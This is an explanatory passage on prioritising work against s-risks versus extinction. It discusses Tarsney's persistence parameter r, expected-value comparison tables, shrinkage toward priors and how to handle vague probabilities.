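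Tarsney's example concerns survival, and other projects need their own values of r. Tarsney expects r to be higher for efforts to improve values or institutions, because later generations can undo an improvement or make it anyway. Many efforts to prevent s-risks aim at such improvements. If a campaign for the rights of digital minds had an r of 0.001 and a safeguard in AI design had an r of 0.00001, the table implies that the safeguard would be worth about 100 million times as much, all else being equal. An AI that kept its original goals forever could make r very small, whether those goals were good or bad.

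The model leaves out the possibility that civilisation survives but drifts between good and bad conditions, so that ensuring its survival has an expected value close to zero. Tarsney thinks an almost exact balance would be an unlikely coincidence, but says the worry deserves investigation. The worry is especially serious for s-risks, since a society that avoids astronomical suffering for a thousand years could still cause it later.

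The main objection is that r is as vague as the probabilities it was meant to replace. Tarsney calls r the hardest number to estimate and can't rule out values as low as 10^-20. It depends partly on how often intelligent life arises elsewhere, and plausible estimates of that span more than 200 powers of ten. A donor whose range for r includes 0.000135 still can't say which option is better without choosing a best guess.

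### When a tenfold change matters

Some decisions don't require a precise probability. Suppose someone lowers their estimated chance of an s-risk from 1% to 0.1%. The table shows how this would affect four choices if they follow expected value. The assumptions are that extinction has a 5% chance, that an s-risk would be ten times as bad, and that work on either risk reduces it by the same proportion.

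| Choice | At 1% | At 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| One person's s-risk work, or preventing 1,000 human-years of suffering for certain | s-risk work is 10^15 times better | s-risk work is 10^14 times better |
| S-risk work, or preventing extinction | s-risk work is twice as good | preventing extinction is five times as good |
| Work on a route behind 60% of the risk, or one behind 40% | the first is 1.5 times as good | the first is 1.5 times as good |
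| Funding the threat research, or doing nothing | funding is better on the best guess | funding is still better |

The first row uses the one in a trillion chance of success from the earlier example. Even dividing the estimate by a million would not change that choice. The comparison with extinction is much closer because both stakes are enormous, so a tenfold change reverses it. In the last two rows, a lower overall risk reduces every figure equally, so the ranking would change only if the estimate fell more for one route than for another, or more for the benefit of the research than for its side effect.

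The number of people already working on each problem can matter as much as its probability. If ten times as many people work on extinction as on s-risks, and each additional person achieves proportionately less, then one more person could do as much good working on s-risks as on extinction, even if s-risks are a tenth as likely. The small number of people working on s-risks is therefore an important part of the case for joining them.

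A tenfold change in a raw estimate has less effect for someone who shrinks estimates towards a prior. When the spread of the prior is 1, Project B's raw estimate has a weight of only 0.2, so dividing it by ten lowers the final figure by a factor of about 1.6, which is too little to reverse a two-to-one lead.

If expected value is the right guide, the Center for Reducing Suffering's claim that the probability of s-risks is "not negligible" is enough to make reducing them competitive with projects that are certain to help a few people, but it doesn't show that s-risks deserve priority over extinction. Critics who say that s-risks are a tenth as likely as extinction do compare the two, but their argument is incomplete without an estimate of how much worse an s-risk would be.

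Dickens planned to use the spreadsheet to choose a broad cause, then build a separate model for each organisation and check it against a list of factors that are hard to quantify. The Center on Long-Term Risk was one possible recipient, partly because of the result with the arithmetic error.

How someone handles vague probabilities can change their priorities more than a tenfold change in the estimate. According to DiGiovanni, people who set aside the consequences they are clueless about should arguably focus on near-term causes. Those who trust their best guesses should weigh as many strange possibilities as they can, then look for whatever does best. Those who think only cautious steps are justified might save their money until the situation is clearer. Vinding recommends doing research to improve the estimates and building up resources that can later go to whichever cause turns out to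 matter most.
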